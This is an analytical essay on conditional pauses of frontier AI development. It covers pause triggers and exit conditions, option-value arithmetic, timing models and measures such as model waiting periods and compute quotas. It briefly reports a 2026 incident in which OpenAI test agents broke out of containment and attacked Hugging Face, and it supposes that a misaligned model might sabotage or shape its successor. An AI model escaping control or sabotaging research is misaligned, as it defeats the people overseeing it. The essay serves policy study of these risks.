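# Reversibility and transparency as conditions for pausing frontier AI development

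## What a conditional pause is and why the question arose

A conditional pause on frontier AI development is a temporary stop to defined activities, such as training models above a set level. It starts when an agreed event (the trigger) occurs, and it is loosened or ended when agreed conditions (the exit conditions) hold. Many proposals called "pauses" have had neither a trigger nor exit conditions. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind.

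### How developers make a frontier model, and what a pause could stop

Training a new model begins with pretraining, the largest stage. The model is an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of data. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

Later training makes the text predictor useful. Developers show the model good answers, collect human ratings of its output, and set it tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a faulty program. They then adjust the weights to make successful responses more likely. This stage produces agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Staff test the model and usually use it inside the company before releasing it. Most companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but some publish the weights for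 anyone to download.

A finished model helps to build the next one. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). It reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

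A pause could apply at several stages of AI development, and the choice of stage matters a great deal. The open letter that began the public debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was aimed at training. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. Elon Musk has focused on the last stage, public release. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

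Withholding release would address only some dangers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents, still under test, broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. Stopping only pretraining would also be incomplete, since later training can keep improving models that already exist. Amodei's list of things one might limit, quoted in The Indian Express, includes training compute (the computing power that goes into a model), the nature of training runs, and the use of AI inside a company to improve AI. The last of these is closest to what worries him most, and is probably also the hardest for an outsider to see.

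### Pause, pacing and ban

Pacing means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Pacing is clearly different from a pause on paper, but the difference narrows once pacing has rules. The Indian Express reports that Amodei imagines a series of checkpoints, which a model passes only with a certificate that its alignment matches its capabilities. A company whose model cannot get the certificate has to wait. For that company, the checkpoint is a conditional pause, with the capability level as the trigger and the certificate as the exit condition.

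The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across cognitive work) until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The prohibition is not formally permanent, because the statement names two conditions for lifting it. But the statement doesn't say how to measure either condition or who would declare them met, so the prohibition may last as long as a permanent one. In practice, a conditional pause differs from a ban mainly in that somebody can check whether the condition for ending it has been met.

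### Two things that people call reversible

Supporters of a pause often describe it as reversible, while critics of AI development often describe the technology as irreversible, so the two claims are about different things.

Reversibility can apply to both a restriction and the advance it holds back. A restriction is reversible if its makers can lift it at known cost and speed, leaving no lasting obstacle to resuming. An advance can be harder to undo. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, and the company cannot recall the copies. Similarly, once researchers elsewhere know that a training technique works, and roughly how, they will still have that knowledge even if a later rule forbids using the technique.

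In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, security researcher Muhammad Amir argues against the pause on the grounds that knowledge that has spread "cannot be uninvented". Among other examples, he cites June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everybody, and it remarked that the vulnerability at issue was already reproducible in rival systems. A company can turn its servers back on, but shutting them off did not remove the capability from other systems.

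Amir concludes that the power to stop is gone. His example supports that conclusion for capabilities that several companies already have, but it suggests the opposite for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, because a restriction can achieve things before an advance spreads that it cannot achieve afterward.

### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's call for an option

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols,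 subject to outside audit. The protocols were to be strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter gives the pause a demanding purpose but no trigger or exit condition. No measurement set the starting date, no test would have shown whether six months had been enough, and the words "at least" left the end open. The limit on which systems could be trained was also unclear. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the Future of Life Institute, in its answers to questions nine days later, refers to models "larger" than GPT-4. These limits are different because a small model can outperform a larger one.

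Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI and ethics, argued that the letter neglected present misuse of AI and focused on hypothetical future threats. Others said that a pause would slow innovation and give an advantage to whoever kept developing AI. Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he writes that studying their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The leading labs did not adopt the pause. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, called for legislation in its retrospective, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

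Anthropic made its own conditional promise that year, setting limits for itself and pledging to halt work that might be dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, it loosened the pledge in early 2026 and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic raised the subject again a few months later, on 4 June, in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people do less and less of the work. They reported that the longest software task a model could finish had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. They did not claim that any system could yet design its own successor, and they called that outcome "not inevitable". But they argued that the world would be better off with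 "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work, so that society and alignment research could keep up.

The essay is more specific about what a pause needs than most of its coverage suggested. Anthropic says that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others had stopped. A credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The company concedes that this is hard, since training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, a lab that continued in secret could take the lead, and earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build. A single lab could stop immediately, but Anthropic says this would mostly change which lab is ahead. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the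 same, so its offer depends on the conduct of rivals as well as on danger.

In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, observes that Anthropic says it must be settled what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate, but settles none of these. "A pause toward what, exactly?" he asks. He also asks what alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume, how well people would have to understand a model's internal workings, and who would verify the governance arrangements. He argues that without answers to these questions, a pause merely defers the problem.

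Hahn overstates the essay's request when he describes it as a call for a worldwide pause. Anthropic asked for the ability to have one and promised research and meetings on how it might work. It doesn't need to provide a full set of terms for a pause it has not proposed to start. Most of Hahn's criticism still holds, because an option to pause doesn't exist until somebody writes down its terms. Hahn also argues that nuclear arms control worked by managing deployment through verified treaties and never paused physics research, a point that proposals often leave out of the nuclear comparison.

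Other critics questioned the premise of a pause or its prospects. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, the emergency that would justify a pause never arrives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* takes the danger seriously, warning that operators may no longer understand a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms, but argues that Anthropic left out one of the great obstacles to controlling the race.

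### Where the parties stood in December 2026

By autumn the debate had shifted from whether to slow down to how. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI was now speeding up AI development across the industry, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do with greater capabilities. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction of his proposals.

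Even so, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He wants legislation instead, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. "Infeasible" is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in June about verification, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with wanting the option to pause, unless he means a general stop now and his colleagues meant a pause later. He also says in passing that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. This is also a conditional pause, but it would be triggered by a change in one company's beliefs.

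OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. On 30 November it proposed that limits on superintelligence should change as confidence in safety changes, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. A developer that did not would presumably have to stop at that threshold.

Campaigners want an actual pause, though they differ over what would end it. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, gives two different conditions. It asks for a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and also for a pause on the most powerful AI until a global treaty is drafted. The treaty could be drafted years before companies can offer that proof, or after. In November, Pause AI UK led a march of hundreds of people through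 London. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes one marcher who wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until it can be done safely. At a rally of about 150 people outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, protesters demanded a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that a former software engineer there gave a reason Anthropic could also have given: if only one company slows, its rival takes the lead, and if only America slows, China does.

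Donald Trump opposes any restraint on AI development. In September the US president blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to competition with China and notes that Congress was divided and inactive. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything to "control and stifle" superintelligence, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. His government has been less hostile to transparency. According to Amodei, the voluntary accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Washington also set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

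Some sceptics object more to who would control a slowdown than to the slowdown itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. He also points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Amir would give up on stopping altogether and focus on restraints that each state has reason to keep whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal decisions.

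Anthropic's three requirements (a trigger, a way of lifting the pause, an adjudicator) leave out the scope of the stop, and its demand for verification presupposes that there is something on record to verify. A workable conditional pause has to answer six questions:

- What stops: pretraining, later training, the use of models to build other models, release, or some combination?
- What measured event or threshold starts the pause?
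- What must be true before the restriction loosens or ends?
- Who decides that the trigger or the exit condition has been met, and who can overrule them?
- What do developers and states disclose while the pause lasts, and to whom?
- Who checks that the disclosures are true and that the work has actually stopped?

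## Why reversibility and transparency matter to the case for a pause

The argument for waiting before an irreversible step comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop wilderness if its future value is uncertain. Nobody can restore a valley after flooding it, so if better information is on its way, preserving the valley has an extra value because its owners can still choose whether to develop it when the information arrives. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and Henry, who published a similar result the same year, called it option value. Even somebody who cares only about average outcomes should count this value, because it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. A reading list from the Maxwell School at Syracuse University gives the rule of thumb that people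 should convert a natural resource to other uses more slowly when its future value is uncertain.

The argument for waiting holds only if waiting is the choice that people can undo and if they learn something while they wait. A pause on AI could fail either condition.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose that building a much more capable AI system has a 0.9 probability of being safe, with a gain of 100, and a 0.1 probability of being disastrous, with a loss of 500. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. Never building the system is worth 0, so if those were the only choices, a decision-maker who goes by averages would build it.

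A pause delays the gain and cuts it from 100 to 90. If developers learn during the pause whether the system is safe, they build it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they learn nothing and build it anyway, they take the same risk for a smaller gain, and waiting is worth 81 − 50 = 31. The delay therefore lowers the expected value by 9, while the information raises it by 50.

The pause may also become permanent. Suppose this happens with probability q, and that a permanent pause is worth 0. Even if the pause would otherwise reveal the truth, waiting is better than going ahead only if 81(1 − q) exceeds 40, so q must be below about 0.51.

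That limit is generous because it assumes perfect learning. If the pause has only some chance of revealing the truth, and otherwise reveals nothing, the limit on q tightens quickly:

| Chance that the pause reveals the truth | Value of waiting if the pause can't get stuck | Highest q at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | none |
| 25% | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 56 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 68.5 | 0.42 |
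| 100% | 81 | 0.51 |

Reversibility lowers q, the chance that a pause gets stuck. Transparency lets the people who decide whether to resume learn from the pause, since they can use only what they can see. A pause with neither is worse than no pause. If nobody learns anything from it and it has a 20% chance of getting stuck, it is worth about 25, compared with 40 for going ahead.

The example assumes that everybody agrees on the chance of disaster, which they don't. If the chance is below about 2%, going ahead is better than even a pause that is sure to reveal the truth, because the loss from delay outweighs the value of the information. If it is above about 17%, going ahead has a negative expected value, so even a permanent ban is better. The design of the pause affects the choice only between those two figures. The real range would have different limits, but people whose estimates fall outside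 it have little reason to care whether a pause is reversible. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

The example also leaves out rivals and impatience. If a competitor carries on during the pause, the world may face the gamble anyway, and the party that stopped may lose its lead. People may also abandon a pause before they have learned anything from it.

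### Where the learning would come from

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time at a fixed scale. Learning by doing is dangerous if the technology can't be scaled back down, while learning by waiting postpones the technology's benefits. A pause gives up much of the learning by doing and relies on learning by waiting, so it makes sense only if time at the present scale is informative.

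*AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research may not flourish while capabilities research is on hold, because the two are "almost inseparable". Many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, worry about AI, so this objection does not come from people who dismiss the danger. It counts most against a pause that stops all research. Under a pause on training larger models, researchers could still study existing models, which are much more useful to study than those of 2023.

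In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks the timing of a pause matters a great deal. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once it exists, they can probe the system itself and use it to speed up their work, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In his models, it is therefore often best to pause for months or a few years between building a superintelligent system and deploying it, and often best to build it sooner. A supporter of stopping earlier could reply that a system may be dangerous while it is still inside the company that built it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed on a small scale.

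Bostrom's simplest timing model shows how much depends on the speed of learning. He assumes that people die at a yearly rate $m_0$ of 1/40 without superintelligence, and at a rate $m_1$ of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, because he expects it to cure ageing. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$ as safety work advances. The delay that maximises the expected life-years of people now alive is

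$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Take a starting risk of 20%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives an immediate launch, because waiting buys almost nothing. At 20% a year the best delay is about 3.2 years, and at 90% it falls to about 1.3 years, because the work is soon done. A long wait pays only if safety research is neither hopeless nor very fast.

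*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of keeping the present one in use. A pause removes the first danger for as long as it lasts, but the second builds up month by month, so it matters where the freed computing power goes. Gan compares a version of the pause that gives all of it to customers, leaving none for safety research, with one that moves it from capability research to safety research. Somebody who checked only that no new model was in training could not tell these two versions apart.

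Researchers inside a company may also learn things that nobody outside does. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by assuming that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and often more. The regulator can tighten or relax its limits only in response to what it knows. Better disclosure can't make the regulator's best policy worse, and it may show that a restriction is either unnecessary or too weak.

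Transparency should arguably also come first because regulators need evidence about the risks. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. They want early regulation to make risks easier to identify and study. Otherwise, the companies that hold most of the evidence can argue that there is too little of it to justify action.

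In a more elaborate model, Bostrom supposes that developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it at intervals. The best plan is then not to fix a launch date, but to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. The tests he imagines can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, they improve the expected outcome, provided the people in charge let the results change their decision.

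### The fear of a pause that never ends

According to PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, Bostrom worries that growing alarm could make all AI development taboo or illegal. People would then lose its benefits, including help against other threats to humanity's survival. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, but it takes this worry seriously and responds to it.

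Bostrom's paper describes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", possibly without anybody ever deciding on one. People often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, so decision-makers might postpone resumption each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. This could happen even if each decision-maker's preferences are consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

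He adds that competition would probably prevent endless delay. The worry about endless delay is greatest under a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. If a company uses up its lead to take precautions, its pause ends once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere, but loose enforcement would let it carry on in secret or in the least cooperative states.

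PauseAI replies that a pause should state the conditions for resuming and cover only the largest general models. A narrow scope helps because most AI research would stay legal, and there would still be people with experience of the technology and an interest in its return. Stating conditions helps only if somebody can meet them. PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to build provably safe AI, with no fixed end date, so nothing would force a review if that proof never came. The group also acknowledges that a political compromise, such as a pause in one country or a treaty without proper enforcement, might be worse than no pause at all.

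Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader case against an indefinite pause. He argues that governments might write a permanent pause into law out of a general fear of AI, like the current fear of human cloning. Or they might extend a pause meant to be temporary, and he cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident as an example. Such critics also expect a lasting pause to need more and more surveillance, because better chips and methods would let smaller groups train dangerous models.

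One reply is that governments could also restrict work on better chips and methods, which might take less surveillance than policing everyone who could use them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues from history that existing institutions have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, for a long time without a world government or a police state. It also cites geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, where opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even research without an explicit ban. These cases are good evidence against the fear of tyranny, but they strengthen the fear that a pause would be permanent. If opposition alone can hold a technology back for decades, repealing the formal ban may not end the pause.

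How bad a permanent pause would be depends on whose interests count. In the invented example, it was worth 0, the same as never building the system. Bostrom points out that never building it is not a safe baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers a case where superintelligence would raise the remaining life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 1,400. He calculates that launching it today would lengthen their lives on average if the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. This calculation excludes people not yet born. Two decades earlier, he included them and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's existence by one percentage point.

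Critics attacked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for considering only the interests of existing people. The Swedish writer Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances, though the paper explicitly draws no policy conclusion. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't defend concern for existing people alone as the correct stance, or as his own view all things considered. His account of how a temporary pause could become permanent doesn't depend on whose interests count, so the criticism weakens it less than it weakens his calculations.

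The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that regulating for a pause is itself risky, and he questioned what the extra time would achieve. He sees little reason to think that dramatic gains in the ability to control AI are close. The number of countries, companies and organisations that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast, so regulators would have ever more parties to restrain. In the example's terms, he expects little learning and a high chance of getting stuck, and he observes that societies that set out to manage big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely. He also thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and would place a high value on a successful AI civilisation even if it contained no people.

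His estimate of the danger is near the end of the range where no pause is worth having, and somebody who disagrees with it can discount much of his conclusion. The doubt about learning needs a separate answer. One of his readers argued that a pause could help without any brilliant discovery, because hurried companies make careless mistakes they could avoid by applying what they already know. This seems only partly right to me, and it supports a short pause better than a long one, since applying known precautions takes limited time.

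Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use option value to argue against restricting AI now. They observe that regulation tends to be hard to remove and that changing course after committing to one approach can be difficult and costly, so they think a premature restriction may itself be impossible to undo. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, and to regulate only if the need becomes clear. They reject moratoria on their merits and also think none has a realistic chance of becoming law soon.

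Winter and Bullock's argument is strongest while the next advance can be reversed. If the next model could escape control, or if its methods would spread within months, leaving it unrestricted also closes off options. They partly accept this point, warning that building the capacity to regulate takes years and that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably act too late.

### Easy to lift, easy to abandon

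Making a pause easy to lift lowers the chance that it gets stuck, but it also makes the pause easier to drop when a rival advances or investors lose patience. In the invented example, a successful pause is worth 81, and getting stuck loses all of that value. If people abandon the pause before learning anything from it and then go ahead, the outcome is worth 31, a loss of 50. If q is the probability of getting stuck and s is the probability of abandonment, the pause beats going ahead immediately only when 81q + 50s is less than 41.

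Suppose a rigid pause has a 40% chance of getting stuck and a 10% chance of being dropped early. The sum is 37.4, so the pause is only just worth having. A more flexible pause, with a 10% chance of getting stuck and a 50% chance of being dropped early, has a lower sum, 33.1, which is better. But if the pause can't get stuck and has a 90% chance of being dropped early, the sum is 45, and not starting would be better.

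If the loss from a disaster exceeds 810, abandoning the pause is worse than getting stuck in it. This may explain why people who expect extinction accept an open-ended pause, while those who expect a serious but survivable accident want one that is easy to end.

Anthropic's early promise to halt dangerous work shows how a flexible commitment can weaken. The company could revise the promise on its own, and in 2026 it added an exception for times when it has no significant lead, which is when a lab is under the most pressure to continue.

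Koh and Sanguanmoo offer a way to make a limit on development both flexible and durable. They study an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as the regulator learns more. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result. The worst case covers anything the company might privately know and a range of preferences under which it cares too little about harm or gains too much from success. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. Other rules can break down because the company changes its behaviour to influence future policy, because the regulator's original reasons no longer apply once it learns more, or because the technology has advanced so far that the regulator no longer wants to enforce the rule.

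The result suggests that a pause needs less commitment if its terms already specify how it will change in response to evidence. Lifting the pause when the evidence is good then follows the policy rather than breaking it. But the proof covers a single regulator that can enforce a hard cap on one company. It doesn't address the case of several states, where each may want to keep the limit only while the others do.

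In Gan's model, a regulator commits to a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, to avoid resuming too early, and to a deadline on how late any advance may arrive, to avoid waiting too long. Whether the regulator can keep both commitments depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's scenario takes its figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrative. Without new safety knowledge, the final AI model in the scenario would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so developers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, that would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety research.

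The scenario allows 30 months for development, which is the 18 months it takes at full speed plus a delay of up to 12. Keeping both promises therefore requires safety research to be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed. If it is less productive than that, both promises cannot be kept, and the regulator has to accept either more danger or a longer delay. One workable plan is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the full-speed development path. The stock of computing power will have grown by then, so development will use a smaller share of it. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

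Lifting a pause too early would do less harm if development could be stopped again at any time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to lead to extinction by default, and they favour a halt that could last decades. But they treat building the switch as a separate decision from using it, and argue that even people who doubt the danger should want it. Some of what the switch needs, such as the ability to monitor AI development, is similar to what Winter and Bullock want governments to build while holding off on restrictions.

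Having the means to stop AI development again helps only if there is also the will to do it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes a common belief that society has limited "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months, and shouldn't use it before the danger is acute. The essay questions this reasoning and argues for pausing soon. Bostrom shares some of the concern about pausing early, because if a pause comes before people see the point of it, they may be less willing to accept another when it would help. Nobody has measured whether a pause uses up political support or builds it. If it uses up support, governments that lift a pause early may be unable to get agreement on another, even though they still have the means to stop development.

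## Which measures can be undone, how fast and at what cost

Lifting a restriction doesn't immediately restore the old rate of progress. The delay depends on what the restriction changed. A company can drop a rule about its own research overnight, but if the world has stopped making the chips used to train models, manufacturers first have to start making them again.

Developers need chips, data and staff both to resume work after a pause and to cheat during one. If honest developers could undo a restriction in a week, a cheat could probably escape it almost as fast. Measures that lengthen the breakout time, which is the time a cheat needs to pass the agreed limit, therefore tend to slow the lawful restart too. The four measures below are ordered from the lightest to the most lasting.

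### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human help. But he regards much of AI companies' current internal use of models, such as writing code to filter data, as unremarkable. He proposes using a waiting period to distinguish between the two.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's proposal for a law that would bar anyone from using a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance future ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier.

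During those 14 days, Anthropic may still use the new model for alignment, security and safety work, and it may also use its older models to improve capabilities. The delay to progress is therefore shorter than the wait. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so it loses 2.8 days. Over 90 days it loses 18. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are 7 days and 45 days.

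The 25% figure is invented, but it is probably closer to the truth than a doubling. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic released several models in that year, so each presumably contributed only part of the gain.

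Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of Claude, a number he suspects is too high, and that all progress ceases during each wait. Even on these generous assumptions, the rule would delay that point by only 84 days. If work continues with the older models during each wait, and each new model speeds up work by 25%, the delay falls to about 17 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

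The 14-day wait is close to worthless as a way of buying time, but it is easier to justify as a period for inspection. A misaligned model that works on its successor could sabotage the research or shape the successor to share its own aims, and the wait lets people test the model before it starts that work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. Testers might not find a well-hidden flaw in 14 days, and 60 to 90 days would give them a better chance.

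*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026, includes a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. Customers would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop a successor, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also slow progress more when the danger is greater. Waiting nine months to use new models would have little effect if they barely speed up research, but a large one if they speed it up enormously. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

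To enforce such a rule, somebody must decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. Anthropic's version has the exemptions but no outside enforcement, and the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. A log that an embedded evaluator could inspect would largely address these concerns.

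Tech Trenches also argues that a legally required wait, together with the testing and evaluators Amodei wants, would favour a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market over a smaller one trying to catch up. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which limits the damage to small developers but doesn't help one that is about to reach it.

A waiting period is the easiest of the four measures to undo, because it ends by itself for each model. On the fifteenth day, the company can use the model for everything, and the only lasting effect may be a backlog of postponed experiments. Anthropic could abolish its rule at any time, since Amodei describes it as an experiment. (He has separately delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.) The legal version would be harder to undo. The passage that Häggström quotes lets the agency lengthen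 the wait but mentions no power to shorten it, and an agency that kept extending the wait for one model would in effect ban its use in AI research.

### Rules about what companies do with their chips

A waiting period restricts one model temporarily, whereas the AI Futures Project's main near-term proposal restricts how companies use their computing power for as long as the rule stands. Each frontier company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power on inference for outside customers and 25% on published safety research. The remaining 5% could go to improving capabilities.

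Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power for inference, which left 56% for training and experiments. Going from 56% to 5% would be a reduction by a factor of about eleven. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, and counts that as equivalent to another 5%, so the effective reduction would be by a factor of between five and six. The OpenAI estimate covers one company and is at least a year old, but the 70% rule would plainly shift a large share of computing power from research to serving customers.

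A company could get around the inference rule by selling access to an outside firm, having the firm use the model to generate training data, and buying that data. It could also train on records of its customers' use. The proposal bans both practices, and embedded auditors would check that the inference was really for outsiders.

A harder problem for the safety rule is that most research mixes safety and capability work. A study of how a model reasons may show how to make it both more honest and more capable. The company knows much better than any auditor which use it has in mind. If auditors had to judge what counts as safety research, companies would have a strong incentive to label capability research as safety research, and auditors often couldn't prove otherwise.

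The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this by having auditors enforce publication. Suppose a company uses its safety allocation to find a way to train models for 10% less. The company paid for the computing power but must publish the method, so its rivals get the same saving for free. It would do better to use the allocation for research whose benefits it doesn't mind sharing. Auditors need only compare the records of what ran on the chips with what the company published, which is much easier than judging a researcher's purpose.

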